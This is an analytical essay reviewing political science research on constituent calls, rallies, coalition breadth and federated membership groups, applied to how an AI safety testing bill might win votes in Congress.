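*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2014) tested the effect of constituents' phone calls on all 148 Michigan legislators in 2011. The calls concerned a bill that would require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. The researchers grouped legislators by traits such as chamber, party, committee and past votes on bullying, then randomly assigned them to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The calls were spread evenly over two weeks.

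Legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not strengthen the effect. *Writing Your Representatives* points out that the effect was slightly weaker in the 65-call group, but that the experiment was too small to tell the three call levels apart. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough to get their attention.

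Bergan and Cole also checked whether calls worked better on some legislators than others. Of the ten traits they tested, only party produced a significant difference, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Ten tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Calls had similar effects in close and safe districts, but this is weak evidence that competitiveness doesn't matter, because 148 legislators are too few to reveal modest differences.

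Few groups other than the coalition campaigned for or against the bill, although a conservative Christian group opposed it and some Republicans saw it as a way of promoting gay rights. Bergan expects smaller effects on bills that are better known and more divisive.

### How far the results carry to Congress

These experiments are good evidence that contact can change real votes, but it is much less certain that it does so in Washington, mainly because of scale. A New Hampshire representative has about 3,000 constituents, while a member of the US House has about 761,000. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a 2015 dissertation by Abernathy that put the typical congressional office at 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. The paper's own guess is that the figure is now around 3,000, a volume at which three emails would go unnoticed.

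A Michigan House district had about 90,000 people. If influence depends on contacts per resident, 22 calls there would correspond to about 190 calls in a congressional district and 860 in Utah, which has 3.5 million people. On the same assumption, New Hampshire's three emails would correspond to about 760 in a congressional district and 3,500 in Utah. A national organization with an active local membership could generate this many contacts, which is far more than five volunteers could. These estimates may also be too high, since tripling the calls in Michigan made no detectable difference.

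*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing one outcome takes a median of 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90 percent range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. The model multiplies the vote shift per message by the number of legislators and by the chance that a shift of that size flips the outcome. For Congress, it scales up the Michigan estimate by population and doubles the result because Congress gets more attention. The model assumes that each message has the same effect, which the Michigan results give some reason to doubt. It also spreads messages across the whole legislature, although a real campaign would target members whose votes are uncertain.

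Congress also differs in that its members have staff who answer their phones, face pressure from national parties on major votes, and hear from lobbyists on both sides of most bills. All three experiments measured votes on bills that had already reached the floor or were about to. Most bills in Congress never get that far, and none of the experiments tested whether constituents can persuade a committee chair or party leader to take one up.

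### What rain shows about the Tea Party

One study does trace local activism through to votes in Congress. On April 15, 2009, the day federal taxes were due, the new Tea Party movement held more than 500 rallies against the Obama administration's economic policies. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. Conservative districts would produce both large rallies and conservative votes even if the rallies had no effect, so simply comparing members' votes by the size of the rallies in their districts would not show whether the rallies influenced them.

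Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, avoided this problem by using rainfall. Rain keeps people at home, and nobody chooses where it falls. Their method has four steps.

1. They recorded rainfall on the day of the rallies and counted a county or district as rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch.
2. They worked out how often each place had been rainy on past April days, and compared only places with similar odds. Take two districts where one April day in four is wet. If one of them happened to be wet on April 15 and the other dry, luck made the difference. Without this step they would have been comparing Oregon with Arizona.
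3. They confirmed that rain reduced attendance.
4. They compared how the representatives of rainy and dry districts voted afterward. Their measure was the American Conservative Union's yearly score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the share of selected votes that a member cast on the conservative side. They adjusted for each district's scores in the two previous years, the party that had held the seat, past election results and local demographics.

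Representatives whose districts were dry on the day of the rallies voted more conservatively. Rain on one day in April has no other obvious effect on budget votes months later, so the most likely cause is the larger rallies. The researchers had no attendance figures by district, so they could estimate the effect of a dry rally day but not the effect per protester. For elections, they had attendance figures by county, and the effect was large. In a county of 100,000 people, 100 more protesters was associated with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the Republican share of the vote in 2010. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced a combined effect as large.

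The method depends on rain affecting politics only through rally attendance. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain might affect politics in other ways, since it makes a rally less enjoyable for those who attend and may reduce media coverage. In that case, the study still measures the effect of a successful rally, but that effect shouldn't be expressed per attendee.

Madestam and colleagues think that the rallies influenced members of Congress by changing people's views and habits. Strangers met there, formed local groups and kept working until the election, so members had more to fear from their voters. If members had only read the crowds as a sign of what voters thought, the rallies' effect on them should have faded as polls and other news came in, but it did not.

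No public campaign for AI safety has matched the scale of these rallies. The Tea Party also had the support of most of a major party, and it wanted members to move right on nearly every issue. A campaign for one testing bill asks less of members, but it cannot count on a party to promote the bill in every district.

### Members misjudge what voters want

The New Mexico experiment suggests that legislators would follow local opinion if they knew it. Several later studies found that legislators know it poorly, and that telling them what it is does not always help.

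For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked them to estimate local support for policies on nine issues, and compared the answers with estimates of actual district opinion. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators in those years, above all Republican legislators, and Broockman and Skovron suspect that this partly explains the error.

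Congressional staff make similar mistakes. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) asked 101 senior aides about public opinion in their member's state or district on issues such as gun background checks and limits on carbon dioxide. The aides often misjudged it by wide margins. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information misjudged it more, and aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. The sample is small, and aides who answer surveys may be unusual, but there is no obvious reason for better-informed aides to refuse.

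These findings weaken the case for relying on polls. Most Republicans in the Pennsylvania survey wanted more regulation of AI, but a Republican senator whose staff hear about the issue mainly from technology companies could easily believe that his voters oppose regulation.

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried to correct legislators' misperceptions of what their constituents think. In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 legislators to consult an online dashboard of opinion in their own districts. Despite repeated outreach, only 11 percent opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterward.

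This seems to conflict with the New Mexico result, but the two experiments differed in what they offered legislators. Butler and Nickerson gave them local results on proposals they were about to vote on. Kalla and Porter offered a general reference tool to people who had no immediate use for it. If that explains the difference, a poll of Utah on AI regulation would be most useful to a staffer in the week before a vote. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

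Offices also notice some constituents more than others. For *Constituency Representation in Congress* (2010), Kristina Miler interviewed House staff about health and energy policy and compared the constituents they had in mind with the groups that had a stake in the district. Staff thought more readily of constituents who contacted the office or gave money, and overlooked others with just as much at stake. Race can also affect whether constituents get a reply. In an experiment by Butler and Broockman, summarized by 50CAN, state legislators answered 60.5 percent of emails signed with a typically white name and 55.3 percent of identical emails signed with a typically Black name.

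These studies count against the idea that Congress will act on AI safety because a majority of the public wants it to. But they also mean that a modest number of people who keep in touch with an office can shape its view of what the whole state wants.

### What happens to a call, an email or a visit

Congressional offices handle most contact as a sorting job. Practice varies, but the usual sequence is roughly this.

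1. A junior staffer or intern checks that the person lives in the district or state, usually by address. Offices generally set aside messages from elsewhere, or forward them to the right member.
2. The staffer logs the contact in a database under an issue or bill number, with the position taken.
3. Staff group similar messages and send one approved reply to all of them.
4. Senior staff, and sometimes the member, see a periodic tally of the issues that drew the most contact, perhaps with a few striking personal letters.

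Geography matters at the first step, because a Utah office does not count emails from Berkeley in its tally, even if there are a thousand of them. At the fourth step, an issue that doesn't reach the top of the list may never reach the member, so it makes sense for a group to concentrate its calls in the days before a decision.

Advocacy groups write form emails for supporters to send with a click. Staff can log hundreds of them in minutes as a single entry, and they know how little effort each one took. *Turning Out the Grassroots*, a study based on interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and staff in state legislatures, found that email campaigns work only in rare conditions, and then only modestly, while personal conversations by phone or in person matter more.

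Phone calls are harder to ignore because somebody has to answer them. Ellsworth, a former aide in a member's Utah office, says in Hot Air's *Here's why you should call, not email, your legislators* (2016) that heavy call volume could bring an office to a halt and sometimes led the member to issue a public statement. When her office got many calls on a subject, she alerted the Washington office, and senior staff agreed on a response. She was describing large numbers of calls, though, and a dozen would not have had that effect.

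Visitors usually meet an aide rather than the member. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* tells supporters to allow four to six weeks to get an appointment, plan for about half an hour, and ask for something specific, such as cosponsorship of a numbered bill. It recommends meeting with the Washington office, even online, because local offices mostly help people with problems such as late benefit payments. Online meetings reduce the advantage of living near Capitol Hill, since someone in Provo can talk to the right aide by video. However, the guide notes that Republican offices are less likely to offer them, which is a problem for a cause that needs Republican votes.

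Some AI campaigns have not fit this system well. *Writing Your Representatives* found no organized program of messages to Congress on AI safety when it was published. A form letter from the advocacy group ControlAI expressed concern about human extinction without naming a bill. An office that tallies positions on bills has no obvious place to record such a letter, and the member has no specific request to accept or refuse.

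The best-known figures on what influences congressional offices come from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises them on management. In its 2011 report *Communicating with Congress*, 97 percent of staff surveyed said a visit from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided member, and 46 percent said it would have a lot. Close to 90 percent said individually written letters and emails would have some influence, and slightly fewer said so of phone calls, but only about half said so of form emails. In another of the foundation's surveys, 70 percent said fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to make an undecided office consider a request.

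These self-reports are weak evidence. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters, and they were answering a hypothetical question about a member with no position, the case most favorable to voter influence. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that lobbyists say officials listen more to them than to voters, and that both groups may have been hearing what people thought they wanted to hear. The ranking of methods is more believable than the percentages, because an aide who wanted to flatter the public would have no special reason to rate form emails poorly.

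Two laboratory experiments by the political scientist Michelle Chin provide somewhat better evidence because they had staff make choices. In the first, which 50CAN describes, 69 House schedulers and senior aides built a mock calendar from a set of meeting requests. They favored constituents, and a requester's link to a political action committee, which raises campaign money, made no significant difference. A second experiment with 96 aides also found that being a constituent mattered most. But aides may behave well because they know a researcher is watching, and a later field experiment found that donors got access to senior officials far more often than other constituents.

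Senators can tailor their letters to a constituent's views, so a friendly reply does not prove that anything has changed. Christian Grose and colleagues sent each of the 100 senators two letters several weeks apart, one from a constituent who favored immigration and one from a constituent who opposed it. Fifty-six senators answered both. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention their pro-immigration actions when writing to the constituent who favored immigration. In a companion survey, tailored letters made people who disagreed with the senator much worse at identifying the senator's position. AI safety groups would do better to judge support by cosponsorships and votes than by friendly letters.

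### When contact is likeliest to matter, and whether AI bills fit

Contact probably matters most when few people are talking about the bill, the member is undecided, the party has no firm line, and the callers are clearly constituents. The Michigan bill met all of these conditions fairly well.

Miller and Stokes found the strongest link between constituents' opinions and members' votes on civil rights, the most heated issue they studied, while Bergan expects calls to matter less on heated issues. Both can be right, because members already know what their voters want on a famous issue and learn nothing from one more call. On an obscure issue, a few calls may be all the information they have. AI safety bills were still fairly obscure in late 2026, though concern was rising. If another serious incident makes AI safety a top news story, public opinion will influence members more and each call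 will influence them less.

Many members have not yet taken a position on testing or audits, though the president is hostile to mandatory rules and could harden Republicans against them. That makes 2027 a better time to reach undecided Republicans than a year when their leaders have told them how to vote. But AI companies lobby heavily, and none of the experiments tested whether constituents can influence members when a well-funded opponent is lobbying against them.

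The need for constituents is the hardest condition for AI safety to meet. Suppose that calls made undecided senators 12 percentage points more likely to support a bill, as they did with Michigan legislators. To gain the four Republican votes needed for cloture, a campaign would have to reach about 33 undecided Republicans, or three-quarters of the 44 Republicans in the incoming Senate. Those senators would come from at least 17 states, and each would need to hear from people who live in their state. If the effect were 20 points, as in New Hampshire, the campaign would need to reach 20 senators from at least 10 states. The true effect in the Senate is probably smaller than either figure, so the campaign would probably need constituents in more states.

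## Is it better to have supporters in many districts or many supporters in a few?

A cause has a limited number of active supporters, so spreading them across more states leaves fewer in each. A campaign has reason to spread out if it needs constituents in at least 17 states to win four Republican senators, but a senator may never hear of a group with only a dozen members in the state. Political scientists have argued about this trade-off for decades, mostly by studying industries that want protection from imports.

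The case for concentrated support starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups organize while others with as much at stake do not. When a law benefits a whole group, members gain whether or not they helped pass it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. One person's effort changes almost nothing in a group of a million, but one company in a group of five may gain so much that it would fund the lobbying by itself. Small groups with a lot at stake per member therefore organize more easily than large groups with little at stake per member.

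Olson's argument was mainly about the size of a group and how much its members have at stake, but later researchers applied it to how close together the members live. People who live near each other can meet easily and notice who isn't helping. Scholars call this the close group hypothesis, according to Parrott's (2016) doctoral dissertation on Congress, *Interest Representation as a Clash of Unequal Allies*. The rival dispersed group hypothesis holds that a group does better when its members live in more districts, because more legislators then have a reason to help it.

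Concentrated supporters can also matter more in elections. In a House primary with 60,000 voters, 4,350 people who vote as a bloc make up 7 percent of the total, enough to decide a close race, while a hundred make up less than 0.2 percent.

### A model with 43,500 supporters

Suppose a cause has 43,500 active supporters. There could be 100 in each of the 435 House districts, 500 in each of 87, or 4,350 in each of 10. Suppose also that a congressional office ignores any cause with fewer than a certain number of supporters in the district.

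| Where supporters live | Supporters per district | Offices reached if 50 are enough | Offices reached if it takes 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 districts | 100 | 435 | 0 |
| 87 districts | 500 | 87 | 87 |
| 10 districts | 4,350 | 10 | 10 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the real threshold, and 43,500 is 100 times 435, not an estimate of how many people would act for AI safety.

The best spread depends on how many supporters it takes for an office to notice. If that threshold is *t*, then *N* supporters can reach at most *N* ÷ *t* offices. With 43,500 supporters, a campaign can reach a House majority of 218 only if the threshold is 199 or lower. The Michigan phone experiment, scaled up by population, suggested about 190 contacts per congressional district. At that threshold, the campaign could reach 228 offices, but only if every supporter called and about 190 of them lived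 in each of those districts. At a threshold of 500, it would need 109,000 supporters to reach 218 offices.

Real offices have no sharp cutoff, so the best distribution depends on how much each additional supporter adds. If the first few callers have most of the effect, which is one reading of the Michigan results, an even spread is best. If an office ignores an issue until it is near the top of the weekly tally, a campaign should build up one district to that level before starting on the next.

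It also matters which members the campaign reaches. Suppose 60 members are undecided on a bill. Having 725 supporters in each of their districts would pass both thresholds in the table. Supporters elsewhere would add no votes, including any number of supporters in ten districts around San Francisco whose members already favor the bill.

A campaign can't move its supporters between districts, so it can only choose where to recruit next. Recruiting takes years, and nobody knows that far ahead which legislators will be pivotal. This is a reason to recruit in more districts than any single vote would require, as long as each chapter is large enough for the legislator's local office to notice.

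### What import barriers show

Trade policy is a convenient place to test these ideas because many industries want less foreign competition, but their workers are distributed very differently. In *Geography, international trade, and political mobilization in US industries*, Busch and Reinhardt (2000) built on their article from a year earlier, which separated two kinds of concentration.

*Political concentration* is the degree to which an industry's workers are clustered in a few districts. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each district's share of the workers and adds up the results. For the even spread in the model, the index is 435 × (1/435)², or 0.0023. For the ten-district version, it is 10 × (1/10)², or 0.1. An industry located in a single district scores 1.

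*Geographic concentration* is physical closeness. Busch and Reinhardt located the center of each industry's workforce, then measured how far workers were from it.

An industry's workers can be close together without being concentrated in a few districts, or the reverse. An industry split evenly among ten districts has an index of 0.1 wherever those districts are, but its workers are much closer together when the districts are neighbors than when they are scattered. A large metropolitan area can also put workers close together while dividing them among many districts.

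The 1999 article found that the industries most likely to win protection through nontariff barriers, such as import quotas, had workers who lived close together but in many districts. The 2000 article suggests why closeness helped. In manufacturing industries exposed to trade, Busch and Reinhardt found that geographic concentration strongly increased workers' agreement on trade policy, their campaign contributions and their turnout at elections. They attribute this to neighbors finding it easier to act together, not to the efforts of political leaders.

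For a membership group, this is a reason to recruit in large metropolitan areas that the cause has not yet reached. Dallas–Fort Worth has more than eight million people, enough for about eleven House districts. Members there could easily meet in person and still be constituents of many representatives, as well as of two senators from a Republican state whose offices would otherwise hear little from the cause. But living near each other isn't enough to make supporters organize, as the low membership of effective altruism groups in the Bay Area shows.

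*Economic Geography, Politics, and Policy* (Rickard 2020), a review of later research, criticizes the distance measure because there is no obvious way to choose an industry's center. For example, if half of AI safety's supporters lived in San Francisco and half in Washington, the center would fall somewhere on the Great Plains, more than a thousand miles from either city. The measure would rate the movement as widely dispersed, even though its supporters were tightly clustered in two places.

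Rickard also points out that researchers often treat small interests as if they must be geographically concentrated. Most American steelworkers live in three states. The ready-mix concrete industry had only 99,800 employees in 2018, but they worked all over the country because wet concrete has to be made near the building site. A small movement can therefore be widespread, though each local group may be tiny.

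Whether concentrated or widespread support helps a group more depends partly on electoral rules. Rickard argues that politicians have the strongest reasons to help concentrated groups in systems like the American one, where the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat, and that proportional systems favor groups spread across the country. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government spent $80 billion to rescue General Motors and Chrysler, both based around Detroit. Sweden, which uses proportional representation, did not bail out Saab, even though 90 percent of the company's workers lived in one town.

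The comparison with Saab is weaker than it looks, because General Motors and Chrysler were much larger and also had dealers and suppliers across the country. Congress also didn't pass the American rescue as a separate bill. The House approved loans in December 2008, but Detroit's concentrated interests failed to win the 60 votes needed for cloture in the Senate. After that vote failed 52 to 35, the administration used money that Congress had already approved for the banks.

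Trade protection is also an imperfect comparison for AI safety legislation because its costs and benefits fall differently. A steel quota gives a few companies a large benefit and costs each consumer very little, so hardly anyone organizes against it. A law requiring safety tests benefits the whole public but puts most of its costs on a handful of AI companies. By Olson's logic, those companies should find it easier to organize than the public does. Parrott makes the related point that a few strong allies may be able to secure a benefit for one industry, but a group with more allies is better placed when a policy needs a majority.

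### Who has friends on the committees

Parrott tested whether groups with members or employees in more districts get better representation on House committees. The study covers groups that lobbied on major financial, health care and energy legislation in 2009 and 2010. Parrott measured their representation in three steps.

1. For each group, Parrott recorded how many of its employees or members were in each of the 435 districts.
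2. A computer drew 10,000 imaginary committees at random from the House, each the same size as the real one, and found the median presence of the group in their members' districts.
3. Parrott then ranked the real committee against the imaginary ones. Commercial banks were in the 98th percentile on the Financial Services Committee, meaning that its members' districts had far more banking than chance would predict. Labor unions were in the 42nd percentile on Energy and Commerce, slightly below what chance would predict.

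Across the three committees studied, groups present in at least 90 percent of districts ranked about 11 percentile points higher than other groups, after adjusting for size, type and concentration. A group's total membership and revenue made no consistent difference. Neither kind of concentration had a consistent effect, which supports the dispersed group hypothesis over its rival.

However, the full model explains only about 5 percent of the variation among groups. Business groups ranked about 21 points higher than others, roughly twice the advantage of being present nearly everywhere. Parrott attributes this to their control over local jobs, which an AI safety chapter lacks. The study also looks at who sits on a committee, not how members vote, and banks or hospitals differ from narrower interests in many ways besides location. It offers moderate evidence that being present in more districts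 helps a group find allies, but none that a few scattered volunteers would have the same effect as a bank branch.

### Spreading the work on purpose

Some organizations consider Congress when deciding where to do business. The standard example is a defense contractor that buys parts from suppliers in dozens of states, then tells each member of Congress how many local jobs the work supports. This appears to build support for a weapon almost everywhere, although the contractor may also choose suppliers for ordinary business reasons.

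The F-22 fighter shows the limits of spreading support widely. Lockheed Martin, which built the plane, promoted it as a source of 95,000 jobs in 44 states. In July 2009 the Senate nevertheless voted 58 to 40 to remove money for seven more planes, after President Obama threatened a veto and the defense secretary opposed buying them. Two of the plane's leading defenders were Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, where Lockheed assembled it, and Chris Dodd of Connecticut, where another company built its engines. Senators whose states had only a few small suppliers could vote against the plane with little political risk.

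Research on defense votes broadly fits this case. Mayer (1991), in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting*, found that in votes on major weapons, members' views on defense mattered much more than the contracts in their districts. Thorpe (2014), in *The American Warfare State*, found more support for military spending among members whose districts depended heavily on defense work, often in areas with few other large employers. A few jobs in every district seem to matter less than heavy dependence in some districts. In the model, a contractor with suppliers in many districts is still below the threshold in most of them.

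An AI safety group has no contracts to distribute, so it can only broaden its base by recruiting people in many districts. Supporters of climate policy later had something closer to contracts in clean-energy investment. AI companies have jobs and data centers to place, so they could build a broad local presence of their own, though data centers have also created opposition to them in places such as Howell Township.

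### Breadth of place and breadth of kind

A coalition can be diverse in where its members live or in the kinds of people it includes, and these two kinds of diversity solve different problems. An association of software engineers with a chapter in every state is geographically broad, but its members all do similar work. A coalition of doctors, pastors, police chiefs and union officials includes more kinds of people, but it is geographically narrow if they all live in Berkeley.

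*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) measured the variety of interests for and against 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. It used data from MapLight, a nonprofit that records which organizations publicly support or oppose each bill. Lorenz sorted the organizations into 430 industries and causes, then counted how many of these categories were on each side. Three drug companies would count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group would count as three.

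Lorenz expected diversity to matter to committee chairs, who have little time and don't want to waste it on bills that will die later. In his model, the expected value of taking up a bill is its value to the chair multiplied by the chance that it will pass:

expected value = *V* × *P*(passing, if the committee considers it)

Suppose a chair values a strict testing bill at 10 but gives it a 5 percent chance of passing, for an expected value of 0.5. A mild reporting bill is worth 4 to the chair but has a 30 percent chance, for an expected value of 1.2, so the chair takes it up first. If a wider coalition persuades the chair that the testing bill has a 15 percent chance, its expected value rises to 1.5 and it moves ahead.

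The results fit the theory. When a bill's supporters came from about 18 more industries and causes relative to its opponents, the chance of a committee markup or favorable report was about 9 percentage points higher. Campaign contributions had no clear effect. Once Lorenz accounted for diversity, bills with more supporting organizations were less likely to be considered. That result is hard to interpret because the number of groups and the number of interests usually rise together, but it suggests that a tenth AI safety organization adds much less to a letter of support than a first nurses' association.

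Lorenz did not assign coalitions to bills at random, so some of the effect may arise because bills that already look sensible or likely to pass attract more kinds of supporters. MapLight also chose bills that were in the news or moving forward, and committees reported 21 percent of them, compared with 7 percent of all bills. Eighteen additional interests is also a lot for a young movement to recruit.

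In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz argues that a coalition of varied interests can connect with local interests in more members' districts. Hospitals may have influence with one representative and farmers with another. Two Republican bills from 2017 are examples. The health care repeal failed, and its opponents came from many more kinds of interests than its supporters did. The tax cut passed even though more organizations opposed it than supported it, and its supporters were more varied than its opponents.

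Diversity mattered more when the parties split control of the government, especially for bills from the majority party. They will split control in 2027, when Democratic chairs will have many AI bills to choose from and good reason to look for ones that could survive a filibuster and a veto.

*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) studies advocates for poor Americans before the 1996 welfare reform and argues that they made up for having little money by working with unlikely allies. As Lorenz summarizes the theory, partners bring different skills and contacts, and legislators find agreement among unlike groups more believable. Such coalitions are also hard to hold together, so the effort is a sign that the members care. The 1996 law still ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, so a diverse coalition may win changes to a bill without being able to stop it.

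Other research finds that diversity doesn't always help. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions were more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less successful on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about broad support when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure gives unlike partners a reason to cooperate. When few groups are involved, a diverse coalition still has to work to reach agreement but gains less from it.

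Junk measured how much attention an issue got from lobbyists rather than voters. AI safety can get little attention from the public and still draw many lobbyists in Washington. If it does, Junk's results favor a diverse coalition for a major testing bill. A technical clause, such as the one on whether nonprofit evaluators qualify for a license, might attract only a few specialists. On such a clause, a small, like-minded group that knows the subject may do better than a coalition that has to consult twenty partners about the wording.

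Diverse coalitions can also be useful outside Congress. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied joint comments on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions with many types of organizations, but not from coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. An AI safety law would probably leave many details to an agency, so a diverse coalition could still help after the law passed.

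Congress is different because it needs votes from both parties. A coalition of unions, environmentalists, civil rights groups and consumer advocates would score well on Lorenz's measure but might win over no Republican senators. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), a podcast interview with the political scientist Jesse Crosson, describes groups that take positions outside their own subjects to support their party's other allies. Crosson thinks this may prevent them from building the broader coalitions they need to pass laws. A church network in Texas may therefore help AI safety legislation more than another progressive group in Washington, because it adds a new kind of supporter, a new place and possibly a link to a different party.

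### What a few districts can still win

A concentrated group can give one legislator a strong reason to specialize in its issue. Few members have time to learn how AI companies test their models, but a representative who constantly hears about it from constituents is more likely to do so. That person can introduce bills, recruit cosponsors and question witnesses, none of which requires a majority. Congress needs at least one such champion before other members' support for a bill can matter.

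A legislator who champions a group's cause can do more for it as a committee chair. Lorenz examined House committees whose chairs changed for reasons apparently unrelated to the committee's agenda, and found that the new chairs could steer attention toward issues they personally cared about. Party leaders limit this power more than they once did, but a group concentrated in a chair's district may still benefit from it.

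The districts with the most AI safety supporters are also home to many AI company employees and investors. Zoe Lofgren, a contender to chair the House Science Committee, represents part of Silicon Valley. In 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Having many supporters in a district doesn't guarantee a sympathetic representative when the industry is just as concentrated there. A member from a district with no AI companies might find it easier to support strict rules.

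Concentrated support helps most in a legislature where the supporters make up a larger share of the people it represents. The Bay Area has about 2 percent of the country's people but nearly a fifth of California's. Supporters who are a small minority in national politics can therefore be a significant group in Sacramento, and California has since passed a narrower AI safety law. Developers that want to do business in a state of 39 million people have to take its rules seriously, so a state law can influence companies nationwide. But Congress could override that law by passing a federal preemption law, with votes from states where the movement has hardly any members.

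## What do organizations with local chapters add?

Advocates who need members in those states can sign people up for a national mailing list or organize them into local chapters. A federated membership organization joins its local chapters into state bodies and a national one, as the American Legion, the PTA and the American Farm Bureau Federation do.

Members pay dues, meet in their chapter and elect its officers. Chapters send delegates to a state convention, and state bodies send delegates to a national convention, where they vote on policy and choose national leaders. Each level of the organization corresponds to a level of government.

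| Level | Main work | Officials it mostly deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Local chapter | Recruits members, holds meetings | US representative, city and county officials |
| State body | Starts chapters and helps weak ones | Both US senators, governor, state legislators |
| National body | Employs lobbyists, holds the convention | Committee staff, party leaders, federal agencies |

Part of each member's dues goes to the state and national bodies. If 43,500 supporters paid $40 a year and half of that went to the national office, it would have $870,000 a year, enough for seven or eight staff. That is very little compared with a super PAC that has $100 million. But the dues would keep coming in even if a large foundation changed its priorities, and most AI safety groups cannot count on their funding surviving such a change.

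### From the national office to a representative

Suppose a House committee will mark up a testing bill in three weeks, and one of its undecided members represents Omaha. A federation with an active chapter there might proceed like this.

1. Delegates at the last national convention made testing a priority, so the national staff can support the bill without consulting anyone. Their lobbyist finds out which committee members are undecided.
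2. The lobbyist calls the president of the Nebraska state body, who knows the officers of the Omaha chapter and which of them the representative might listen to.
3. The chapter president picks four members for a meeting while the representative is home for the weekend. They are a nurse, a retired Air Force officer, a software engineer and a shop owner who has voted for her. They practice the night before.
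4. They ask her to vote for the bill in the markup. She says that testing would cost small companies too much.
5. The chapter president passes this on to the lobbyist, who works with committee staff on an exemption for small developers.
6. After the markup, the chapter tells its members how she voted.

A lobbyist working alone could have drafted the exemption but would not have been her constituent. An organization with only a mailing list could have emailed everyone in Omaha, but it would not have known whom to send to the meeting and might never have heard her objection. The chapter's advantage is that its officers already know both the members and the district, though the chapter loses this advantage if its president stops responding.

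### How the largest associations grew

In *A Nation of Organizers*, Skocpol, Ganz and Munson (2000) tested many writers' assumption that American voluntary groups began as small local clubs and joined together later, if at all. They searched directories and histories for every US association, apart from churches and political parties, that had ever enrolled at least 1 percent of American adults, or 1 percent of men or women if it admitted only one sex. They found 58, and studied the 46 that had reached that size before the 1940s.

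Of the 46 associations, 34 had local, state and national levels. Only six had chapters that permanently answered directly to a national center. The founders of 28 set out to build a national organization from the start, while only six associations began as combinations of existing groups.

A list of very large organizations provides little information about ordinary towns, so the researchers also went through city directories from around 1910 for 26 cities. On average, 78 percent of the listed groups, including churches and unions, belonged to organizations that extended beyond the city. The share ranged from 63 percent in Boston to 94.5 percent in Rome, Georgia.

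Federated chapters also lasted longer than purely local groups. The researchers followed each group in eight small cities through four directories, spaced about ten years apart, from around 1890 to 1920. They counted a group as stable if it appeared in three directories in a row or in the last two. By this measure, 60 percent of the chapters of the largest federations were stable, compared with 19 percent of the local groups. Only 30 percent of the chapters of smaller federations were stable, and a new AI safety federation would be small for years.

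Skocpol and colleagues give several reasons why national organizers built local groups. A group with members at every level could put pressure on both Congress and the state legislatures. The US Constitution also offered a respected model that everyone understood, which helps explain why even purely social orders copied it. And national leaders could not visit every town themselves. State bodies gave other people a reason to start chapters by offering them a title, a share of the dues and credit for each new chapter.

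The order in which these associations grew fits that explanation. Of 30 federations with usable records, 11 had state bodies in at least 60 percent of the states before they had enrolled 1 percent of adults, and about half reached both thresholds at around the same time. So state bodies were evidently part of how the associations recruited members.

The Knights of Pythias, a fraternal order, came to Minneapolis after David Royal, a member from Delaware, moved there in 1869 to build railway cars. He talked about the order at work over the winter, collected 13 names and wrote to its national leader, who sent forms and instructions. The leader also told him that a member from Indianapolis had just arrived in the city and was trying to do the same. They opened a lodge in July 1870. An AI researcher who leaves Berkeley for Denver could start a local chapter in much the same way today if a national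 organization were ready to help.

The research cannot show that a federal structure makes a group grow, because a federation that failed early would not be among the 46. Skocpol and colleagues note that many federations broke apart in internal fights. The city directories partly answer this objection because they include small and short-lived groups. But large federations also had advantages besides their structure. The Odd Fellows offered companionship and help in hard times, which probably kept many people coming who had no interest in politics. A group that exists only to lobby for AI laws gives people fewer reasons to attend.

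Temperance groups all campaigned against alcohol but had different structures, which makes them useful to compare. The Washingtonians of the 1840s had local groups with few rules and no state or national bodies, and they faded once the first enthusiasm had passed. The leaders of the American Temperance Society kept too much control to hold popular support, and the society became a center for publishing and lobbying. Later temperance groups with elected officers at each level lasted longer.

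### Mothers' pensions

The best-known evidence that such federations changed laws concerns mothers' pensions, public payments to help poor mothers, mostly widows, raise their children at home. Illinois passed the first statewide law in 1911, and 40 states had one by 1920, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Mothers’ Pensions*. For most of that time, most American women could not vote.

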